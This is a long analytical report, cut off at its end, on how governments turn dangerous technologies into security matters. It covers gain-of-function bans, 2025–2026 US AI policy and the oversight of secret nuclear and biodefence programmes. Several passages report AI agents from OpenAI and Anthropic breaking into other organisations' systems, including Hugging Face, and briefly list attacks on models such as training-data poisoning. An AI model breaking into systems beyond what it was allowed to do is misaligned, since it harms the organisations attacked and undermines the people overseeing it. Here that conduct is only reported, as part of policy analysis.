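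In December an advisory board of outside experts, which the government had set up after the anthrax letters, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and asked the journals to comply. This was a security measure, and it brought American policy on biology the closest it came to the first route, because officials responded to a warning by trying to keep the details secret.

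The attempt failed within four months. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and reviewers had copies of both papers. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to control federally funded basic research only by classifying it. It had not classified these experiments, and it could find no workable way to give the missing details only to the foreign health officials who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts, heard that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and changed its mind. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

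Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer, although the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence first. Flu researchers had agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

Accidents then shifted the argument back to safety. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax. Weeks later, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom at the NIH. A group of scientists publicly called for limits on creating new potential pandemic viruses. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals.

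The pause was mainly a safety measure, though officials also mentioned deliberate misuse. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began requiring a special review of such projects before funding them. The policy was meant to reassure the public, but people had little basis for judging it because the department kept the reviewers' names and reports private.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political. Many Americans, including influential Republicans, came to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, whose research the NIH had partly funded. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research, a day before the Biden administration's new rules were due to take effect. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate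 oversight. It also suspended such funding at home until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

The NIH issued notices in May and June 2025 on identifying and suspending the affected projects. The White House approved the new policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy bans all federal support for gain-of-function research that it defines as dangerous. According to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the definition covers seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens.

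NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave federal agencies 90 days to establish an independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance, with both deadlines falling in autumn 2026. Projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the review body and guidance were in place. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

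Officials describe the policy in security terms, and the NIH notice refers to research "posing the greatest risk to our Nation's security". But the ban on domestic research is closer to a safety measure, because it mainly targets work that could accidentally cause an outbreak. The ban on funding work in "countries of concern" has a clearer security purpose. In both cases the government refuses to fund the research but does not take it over. The review body would centralize some decisions, but under published rules and outside the security agencies.

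Secrecy could still grow under the policy, depending largely on how agencies interpret two of its commitments. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims, but also states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing.

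Critics of gain-of-function research have therefore persuaded the government that it is dangerous, but so far the government has restricted the research rather than taken it over. This may be because the research offers a state little that it wants. An enhanced flu virus is useful for planning vaccines, but it would make a poor weapon for a country whose own population could catch it.

Work done only on computers is mostly exempt from the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that scientists may still use federal money to design new forms of biological agents with software, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The ban applies once they plan to make an agent that meets its definition of dangerous. The White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology. In June 2026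 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked Congress to add another civilian control by requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders, because they feared that AI would make biological weapons easier to obtain.

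## What has drawn AI toward security agencies, 2025–2026

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he began removing rules that applied to AI companies. By June 2026 he had asked the NSA to decide which AI models were good enough at hacking to need special handling, and had told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models without delay. Opposition to AI grew over the same period, and in April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The official documents give reasons other than opposition for the policy changes, some of which began before the attack, although the sequence looks like opposition followed by security control.

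### What people object to

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Some critics fear that advanced AI could kill everyone and want governments to pause or ban it. Others live near data centres, which house the chips for training and running AI, and worry about their water and about how the centres' heavy electricity use may affect their bills.

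*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) describes the opposition to data centres as grassroots and bipartisan. Most of it is ordinary local politics, such as speaking at public meetings and pressing officials to refuse or delay a project. Wanting a data centre built somewhere else is not the same as wanting the federal government to take charge of AI. New York State announced a moratorium that would pause construction while officials study the effects on water and the environment, according to the Emirati newspaper The National.

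### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, woke after midnight to find that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". The note suggests a motive but does not show who fired the shots or whether they belonged to a group.

Early on 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors, who have yet to prove their case, accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of throwing it, then walking to OpenAI's headquarters and telling security staff he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported that he was carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. They also attributed to him online writings warning that the race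 to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

In June the authorities said they had foiled a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The National reported that the Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centres among several motives. Even if every allegation is true, there have been only a handful of cases, not a sustained campaign like the one against Huntingdon.

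### Police attention to lawful protest

Some police were watching AI's critics before any of these attacks. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in Philadelphia is one of many fusion centres, offices set up after the September 11 attacks to share intelligence among local, state and federal police. In December 2025 it warned in a bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for the news site The Intercept and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

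The bulletin acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Its evidence included an unnamed internet user's wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects, as a sign of possible violence.

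The shootings and fires of the following spring make the general warning seem more plausible, but they happened in Indianapolis and San Francisco, and watching for disruptive protest in Philadelphia would have done little to prevent them. Sledge and Biddle note that fusion centres had issued similar warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. The bulletin therefore looks like the routine security work that Didier Bigo described, in which professionals apply an existing category to a new group without a leader making a dramatic speech.

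Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, warned at a panel in Washington against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for regulation, with extremism. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, gave the same warning. The National reported that Lubrano said people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage put some of the blame on technology executives who describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything, which may leave vulnerable people feeling that violence is their only option.

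If that diagnosis is right, using the attacks to justify treating AI's critics as a security problem could produce more attacks. Someone who believes that nobody will listen is unlikely to change his mind when the police start a file on his neighbours' campaign. Further violence would give officials a better excuse for harsher measures, including against people who had done nothing violent.

### The foreign-agent warning

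Politicians in Washington have also accused China of being behind the opposition. In June 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Days later Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Cotton said Singham's network of left-wing groups had spent years producing material against American AI infrastructure, and that the Chinese government was ultimately paying for it.

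On 14 September Trump wrote online that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He added: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" Two days later, according to the journalist Klippenstein's *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (2026), the Justice Department warned citizens and foreigners that they could be prosecuted for furthering a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, without notifying the government.

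Klippenstein published the warning with his article and believes it was aimed at AI's critics. But the department did not identify any protests, and he inferred the connection mainly from the timing and from what Trump and Cotton had said. American law has long required people who work for foreign governments to declare it. The requirement generally covers people who act at a foreign government's direction or request, not those who merely share one of its goals.

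Trump's posts and Cotton's letter are securitizing moves that present America's lead in AI as under threat. They partly fit the second route, since officials blamed peaceful critics for endangering the nation. Chinese influence is unlikely to explain worries that about three-quarters of Americans share, though China may well have tried to stir up opposition. Both politicians complained about obstruction, not violence. Cotton wanted prosecutions and Trump wanted data centres, but neither proposed changing who controls AI in the letter or the posts.

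### The campaign for critical-infrastructure status

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would change more. American law uses the term for systems so vital that losing them would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The government already applies it to sectors such as dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to add AI, including models, chips and data centres.

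The group gave three main reasons in ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*:

- Attackers can corrupt a model's training data, copy its abilities by questioning it repeatedly, or tamper with its supply chain, and existing federal programmes do not deal well with these attacks.
- Only a few companies build the models on which everyone else depends, so a fault in one model could spread to many other systems.
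- AI and older infrastructure increasingly rely on each other, which gives an attacker more ways into both.

None of these is protest. The designation would give the industry a lead federal agency and formal channels for sharing threat information. The group also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

Critics see the information-sharing as the danger. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Boguslaw (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. He argues that it would help companies and federal police exchange information about citizens. The prediction is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous, but the Philadelphia bulletin shows that it is plausible.

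Both sides may be right, because channels built to warn a company about hackers could also carry reports about demonstrators. Secrecy could increase too, since under a 2002 law, information that companies voluntarily give the government about critical infrastructure security can be exempt from freedom of information requests. The companies would still own their models and decide what to build, much as British laboratories would if Parliament declared them key national infrastructure.

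### Military demand and the dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces wanted AI long before most people had an opinion about it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used it to analyse video from operations against the Islamic State and other groups. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), told it to adopt AI quickly. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what people intend. ARI also describes the use of AI for targeting in American operations in Iran. A Pentagon directive reported on 3 April, a week before the attack on Altman's home, made a later Maven system a permanent programme.

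Military demand for AI led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, using laws that Congress wrote mainly to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging government systems.

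The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

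On 5 June Trump had made the Pentagon's position general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, restrict its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but lets the government judge what the law allows, whereas Anthropic had wanted a limit of its own.

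The rest of the memorandum aims to expand the use of AI in military and intelligence work. Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption and made the agencies depend on single suppliers while rivals advanced. He called for rapid access to the newest models from several companies, secure computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. He also ordered a classified annex and a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) suggested that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

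NSPM-11 is a clear step towards militarization, but only a partial one because the companies keep their civilian business. It does not mention protesters or the April attacks. Its offer to help companies protect data centres and vet staff appears in a passage about securing advanced AI from threats such as copying by rivals.

Anthropic's objection is the best evidence from 2026 that opposition can lead to tighter control. If the company had agreed to every use, the Pentagon would have had no reason to designate it a risk. This resembles the second route, but the objector was a supplier trying to limit what the state did with its product, and demonstrators outside a data centre have no such power over a military system. The Washington Post was reporting on the feud by early March, so the violence in April could not have started it.

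### Mythos and the June order

On 7 April, between the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software. A year earlier, according to ARI, AI models had been finding such flaws in single or double figures. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged from public evidence that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

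All three events happened within five days, so dates alone can't show whether hacking or violence prompted the government to act. The contents of the order that followed are more helpful. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs agencies to strengthen their computer systems and creates a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate fixes to software flaws. It also sets up a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities before release, in which the NSA has a large role. The only criminals it mentions are people who use AI to break into computers.

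Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gave the same explanation at the time, describing the order as an attempt to improve the country's defences as models like Mythos exposed weaknesses. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. An order motivated by fear of firebombs would have contained different measures, such as guards for executives or longer sentences for arson.

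Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower. The order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises compulsory licensing.

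Rivalry with China therefore gave Trump a reason to put AI into the hands of the military and intelligence agencies, and also a reason to leave its developers alone. The first route, in which fear of a rival leads officials to take control of a technology, may apply when the state has to build the technology itself, as with the atomic bomb, but American companies were already ahead in AI and paying for the work themselves.

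### Would it have happened without protest?

Military demand is probably enough to explain NSPM-11, and hacking to explain Executive Order 14409. Both would make sense even if nobody had protested against data centres. The June order is hard to imagine without a sudden advance in hacking, because it would have had little purpose. The administration had never treated deregulation and military use as opposites. It wanted fewer rules for AI companies and more AI for the Pentagon, and the June documents gave it both, although the title of a reading of them from Fudan University in Shanghai, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), suggests a change of direction.

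Public concern could still have had an indirect effect. Critics had warned for years that AI would make hacking easier, and these warnings may have helped officials quickly understand what Mythos could do. An attack on a prominent executive may also have frightened people in the White House without leaving a written record. The records that would settle this are still closed. On the evidence so far, though, the most important warning in spring 2026 came from a developer describing its own product. Szilard and Einstein had similarly warned Roosevelt about a weapon they wanted America to study.

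### How officials and experts talk about AI

Two studies of the language used about AI give a longer view, though both use material from before the events of 2026. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

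Researchers have found two ways of presenting AI as a security matter. Threat-based language names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based language describes harm that might happen and calls for precautions, usually through regulation. The language government departments used varied with their role. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly about risk. Technical organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity, a framing called macrosecuritization.

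Their counts also bear on the first route. In these texts, "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". If warnings of catastrophe fed directly into military programmes, one would expect the opposite. But the sample is small, the researchers chose it themselves, and it shows which words people used together, not what governments decided.

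Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing AI as a risk, through ordinary policymaking, would produce more durable and cooperative results than treating it as a threat. Their conclusion is partly a judgment about what governments should do, and the word counts cannot prove it.

In the second study, Guo and Zhang compared official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, by mapping which words tended to occur within 15 words of each other. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms. In the European texts, it was linked to "health", and the most influential terms in the network concerned product certification. The best-connected word in the Chinese texts was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability".

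Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. Chinese officials may already routinely describe AI safety as part of state security, without needing a protest or an emergency to prompt them. The American result may be out of date, because the texts included Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. In June 2026 the White House was writing about "technical overmatch" against adversaries.

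### Can predictions bring about security control?

In a March 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argued that people who predict security control of AI help to create it. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht noticed that influential writers increasingly asked how, rather than whether, the state should bring AI into national security.

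He thought several groups gained from this assumption. Leading developers could use secure facilities and close government ties to keep out new competitors. Defence companies could win contracts. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product would accept rules for a strategic one. Others spoke of government control as shorthand for AI being very important. Policy groups then rewrote their proposals in the language of security to prepare for the expected change, which brought it closer.

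Leicht's argument is close to Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner, but Leicht adds a motive for each group. He also says the prediction might fail because private investors were already paying for AI, competition among American companies was working well, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out. He notes that Trump promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan for private investment in computing, almost entirely as a civilian project.

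Events since then support parts of both arguments. The industry's resistance to the May draft was the kind of obstacle Leicht described, and the signed order left AI in private hands. But the armed forces moved much faster than he expected. He had thought that current systems had fairly little military value and that defence contracts for AI were a minor experiment.

Leicht also allowed that an outside shock could override these obstacles, and Mythos looks like one. Its abilities did not depend on anyone's predictions, but predictions may have influenced the response. By the time Mythos appeared, many people in Washington were used to thinking of advanced AI as a matter for the NSA. Different essays might have made the civilian standards institute the obvious choice. There is no direct evidence for this, but it is more plausible than the idea that the essays created the demand for military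 AI.

### The September accord and other civilian responses

The government's most direct response to public fear of AI was a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber and colleagues report that the meeting was meant to address that fear. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and the backlash against data centres had become a problem for Republicans. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems.

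The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them and have a committee of each board read the results. They also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking anything unintentionally. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

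Trump signed an executive order the same day, but it only told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). So when officials did respond openly to public concern, they asked the companies to police themselves rather than classifying AI or giving it to the armed forces. Critics such as Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thought this put too much faith in the companies.

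The administration had its own reasons to go easy on AI companies. It believed that AI was driving economic growth, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists an earlier effort to limit regulation, a December 2025 order intended to protect AI companies from the cost of differing state laws.

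States have responded anyway, New York with a moratorium and California with a lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such a lawsuit can force a company to explain itself in open court.

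Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill would centralize a great deal of power in the new department, but the department would be a civilian body meant to restrain AI. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Calling AI an emergency carries the risk that Wæver saw in campaigners' use of security language, because senators who accept that there is an emergency but reject the ban could decide that the Pentagon should handle it.

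## How well nuclear and biological programmes were overseen in secret

Someone still has to find a technology's faults after a state takes control of it. The United States has run nuclear weapons plants, naval reactors and biodefence laboratories under varying degrees of secrecy since the 1940s, and enough documents are now public to judge how well they were overseen. Technical oversight was sometimes excellent, but public oversight was usually weak and often came decades late.

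### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

The 1946 Act put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the bomb. The commission made plutonium, ran the laboratories and judged the safety of its own work. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the commission also had to promote and regulate that industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, groups worried about reactor safety saw this dual role as an inherent conflict of interest.

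The conflict affected even civilian power stations, which were mostly not secret. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe accident at one might kill up to 3,400 people. When scientists revised the study for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the revision, and the papers came out only in 1973. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had less reason to withhold them.

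In the autumn of 1974, President Ford signed a law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began regulating safety at civilian plants, while a separate energy agency took over research and the weapons complex. The weapons plants therefore still had no outside safety regulator. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review them, but it could only recommend changes.

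### The Hanford release of 1949

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for bombs. Its reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants then dissolved the fuel to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released radioactive iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter remains if the fuel cools for 16 days before workers dissolve it, and only about one part in 2,400 remains if it cools for 90 days.

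In 1949 the air force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford was little use for practice because its precautions kept aircraft from detecting its gases more than two miles away. So early on 3 December, operators there dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, without the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine.

About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity) went up the chimney, according to the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). The National Park Service compares this with about 15 curies from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the total for all radioactive materials at almost 28,000 curies.

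The weather was worse than the plan required, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Some readings on vegetation reached 400 times the long-term limit then meant to protect livestock. Scientists did not yet know that people take in most radioactive iodine through milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass. ACHRE judged the harm to public health quite limited, but thought this was partly luck, because nobody could have planned for this danger.

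Hanford had technical oversight. From 1944 to 1947 it released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, about eighty times as much as the 1949 test released. The commission's advisers then decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable, and by 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. Engineers made these cuts in secret, without public pressure.

But the safety staff also helped to run the test. Jack Healy, who worked in the division responsible for radiation safety, recalled that he himself decided to go ahead despite the weather. After the iodine had settled on the grass, Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to staff negligible but wrote that the safety divisions would resist a repeat.

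Hanford's neighbours had no chance to object, stay indoors or change what they ate. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an Agriculture Department expert and visited local farms to secretly measure radiation in the animals' thyroids. In 1954 officials discussed contaminated fish in the Columbia River, but they gave the public no figures or warning until many years later. They feared an outcry and worried that the figures might reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making.

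ACHRE accepted that the air force had good reason to hide the purpose of the 1949 Hanford test, since the Soviet Union might have learned to disguise its plants. Hiding the purpose did not necessarily require hiding the danger. During many bomb tests, the government warned people of a hazard while keeping the bomb's design secret. The intelligence value of the Hanford test is also doubtful, because the air force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention the test.

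The government kept the test secret until 1986, 37 years after it took place. Officials then ordered a study of the radiation doses people nearby had received, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. Officials did not give full details of 250 deliberate releases near Pueblo Indian lands in New Mexico until 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

### Human radiation experiments

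President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in January 1994, after reports that the government had paid for unethical experiments on people. The committee collected records of about 4,000 experiments from 1944 to 1974. It concluded that most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body and were unlikely to have harmed adults.

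Some experiments were more dangerous. In the 1940s doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. Other researchers gave iodine-131 to children who had no medical need for it. ACHRE estimated that about 500 of those children faced more than minimal risk, and that the experiments would cause 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them.

The Atomic Energy Commission said publicly that secrecy in science should protect only national security. But an internal 1947 memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), asked staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify it as secret.

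Even some of the rules meant to protect patients were secret, so patients could hardly complain when researchers broke them. The commission required informed consent in 1947 but told few of its researchers, and ACHRE found that the commission used the requirement mainly to decide which old experiments it could declassify. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson adopted the Nuremberg Code, the ethical rules that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, in a Top Secret memorandum.

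Oversight of the physical risks was better. Hospitals and universities that wanted radioactive material from the commission had to set up local committees of experts, and a national committee also reviewed their proposals. ACHRE found that institutions widely followed this system. But the system was mainly meant to limit doses, not to ensure that patients had consented, and experiments with external radiation beams seem to have had no equivalent.

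Secrecy cannot explain all of this, because after about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Doctors also mistreated patients in unclassified research. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service left hundreds of black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis and reported the results in medical journals. The study ended only after a former employee told a reporter about it.

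The American Institute of Physics reported in 1995 that the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) had recommended compensation for people whose involvement the government had deliberately concealed to avoid embarrassment or liability. The recommendation came too late for many of them.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, grew anthrax for defensive research. Staff irradiated the spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for uses such as testing detectors. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that it had found live spores in one of these shipments, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). GAO later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

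Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reported that the staff had apparently followed faulty instructions correctly. According to the Pentagon's account in Lincoln Daily News' *Faulty protocols behind*, there was little published research on how to kill anthrax spores reliably, so four military laboratories had each developed their own method. Dugway irradiated large batches and tested them soon afterwards, probably before damaged spores had recovered enough to grow. Investigators retested 33 batches from Dugway and found live anthrax in 17, according to U.S. Forces Korea.

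Better inspection might have caught such a common fault. But no single office in the Defense Department supervised the correction of safety problems at its high-risk laboratories, and inspectors visited some of them irregularly or not at all.

The public learned of the mistaken shipments of live anthrax within days of their discovery. The Pentagon published a review in July that blamed no individuals, and a House subcommittee held a public hearing on 28 July. Burns (2016), in *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*, reported that a general and 11 other people might face punishment.

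Dugway is an example of military control more than of secrecy, because the army was openly sending the material to companies. Because of that openness, a customer was able to test a sample and find the fault, which the army had missed for a decade. Civilian laboratories were careless too. The smallpox found at the National Institutes of Health in 2014 had been in a refrigerator there since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016).

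### Why inspection worked in Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the US Navy's reactor programme, keeps most of its technical requirements secret and has a very good safety record. By 2003 it had operated reactors for a combined 5,400 years or more without a reactor accident, according to NASA (2003), which studied the programme for lessons. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the navy did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

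By a standard statistical rule, a record of 5,400 years without an accident is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one accident per 1,800 years. Evidence about how the programme is run is therefore also useful.

GAO (1991) investigated allegations of unsafe conditions at the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors. Its staff read more than 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. They also invited more than 4,000 employees and subcontractors at one laboratory to contact them outside working hours about any problems. They found no basis for the allegations, although old waste dumps had polluted groundwater.

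Several features of the programme made its inspections effective:

- Inspectors from the programme's field offices carried out 919 formal audits of health, safety and environmental work between 1988 and 1990. At shipyards and training reactors, they can watch work without notice and stop anything unsafe on the spot.
- They record small faults so that workers can fix them before they cause large ones. One site listed 199 radiation-control deficiencies in a month, nearly all minor, and had corrected every one.
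- Engineers who disagree with a proposed decision put their objections in writing, and the programme's director considers them before deciding.
- The director is an admiral with an eight-year term, which makes it harder for a contractor to delay a repair until someone more lenient takes over.
- The contractors who run the laboratories receive a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early.

Naval Reactors is exempt by law from regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although it asks the commission to review its safety analyses for new designs. Its inspectors are independent of the contractors and crews they inspect, but not of the programme itself, which designs and buys the reactors as well as judging their safety. The Atomic Energy Commission also combined these roles, with much worse results.

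The difference may lie in who would suffer from an accident. Submarine crews live beside their reactors. Navy ships also visit more than 50 countries and American dependencies, which let them in because they trust the reactors to be safe. A serious accident could close those ports and cripple the programme. At Hanford, many of the people at risk lived outside the site and did not know they were in danger.

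Public oversight of Naval Reactors is weaker. GAO found no pattern of officials using classification to hide problems, but it questioned 11 secret documents, and officials agreed that six did not need to be secret. One of the needlessly secret incidents was a mild electric shock an employee got from a vending machine. GAO thought the programme's inability to release information had made people more suspicious of it.

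The programme has not always managed money as well as it has managed reactors. GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024) reported that the cost of a new building for used fuel had risen by more than $2 billion, and called for independent analysis of the project. Military discipline alone does not explain the programme's safety record, because GAO has found weaknesses in the navy's oversight of fire safety during ordinary ship repairs.

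### Keeping track of weapons-grade material

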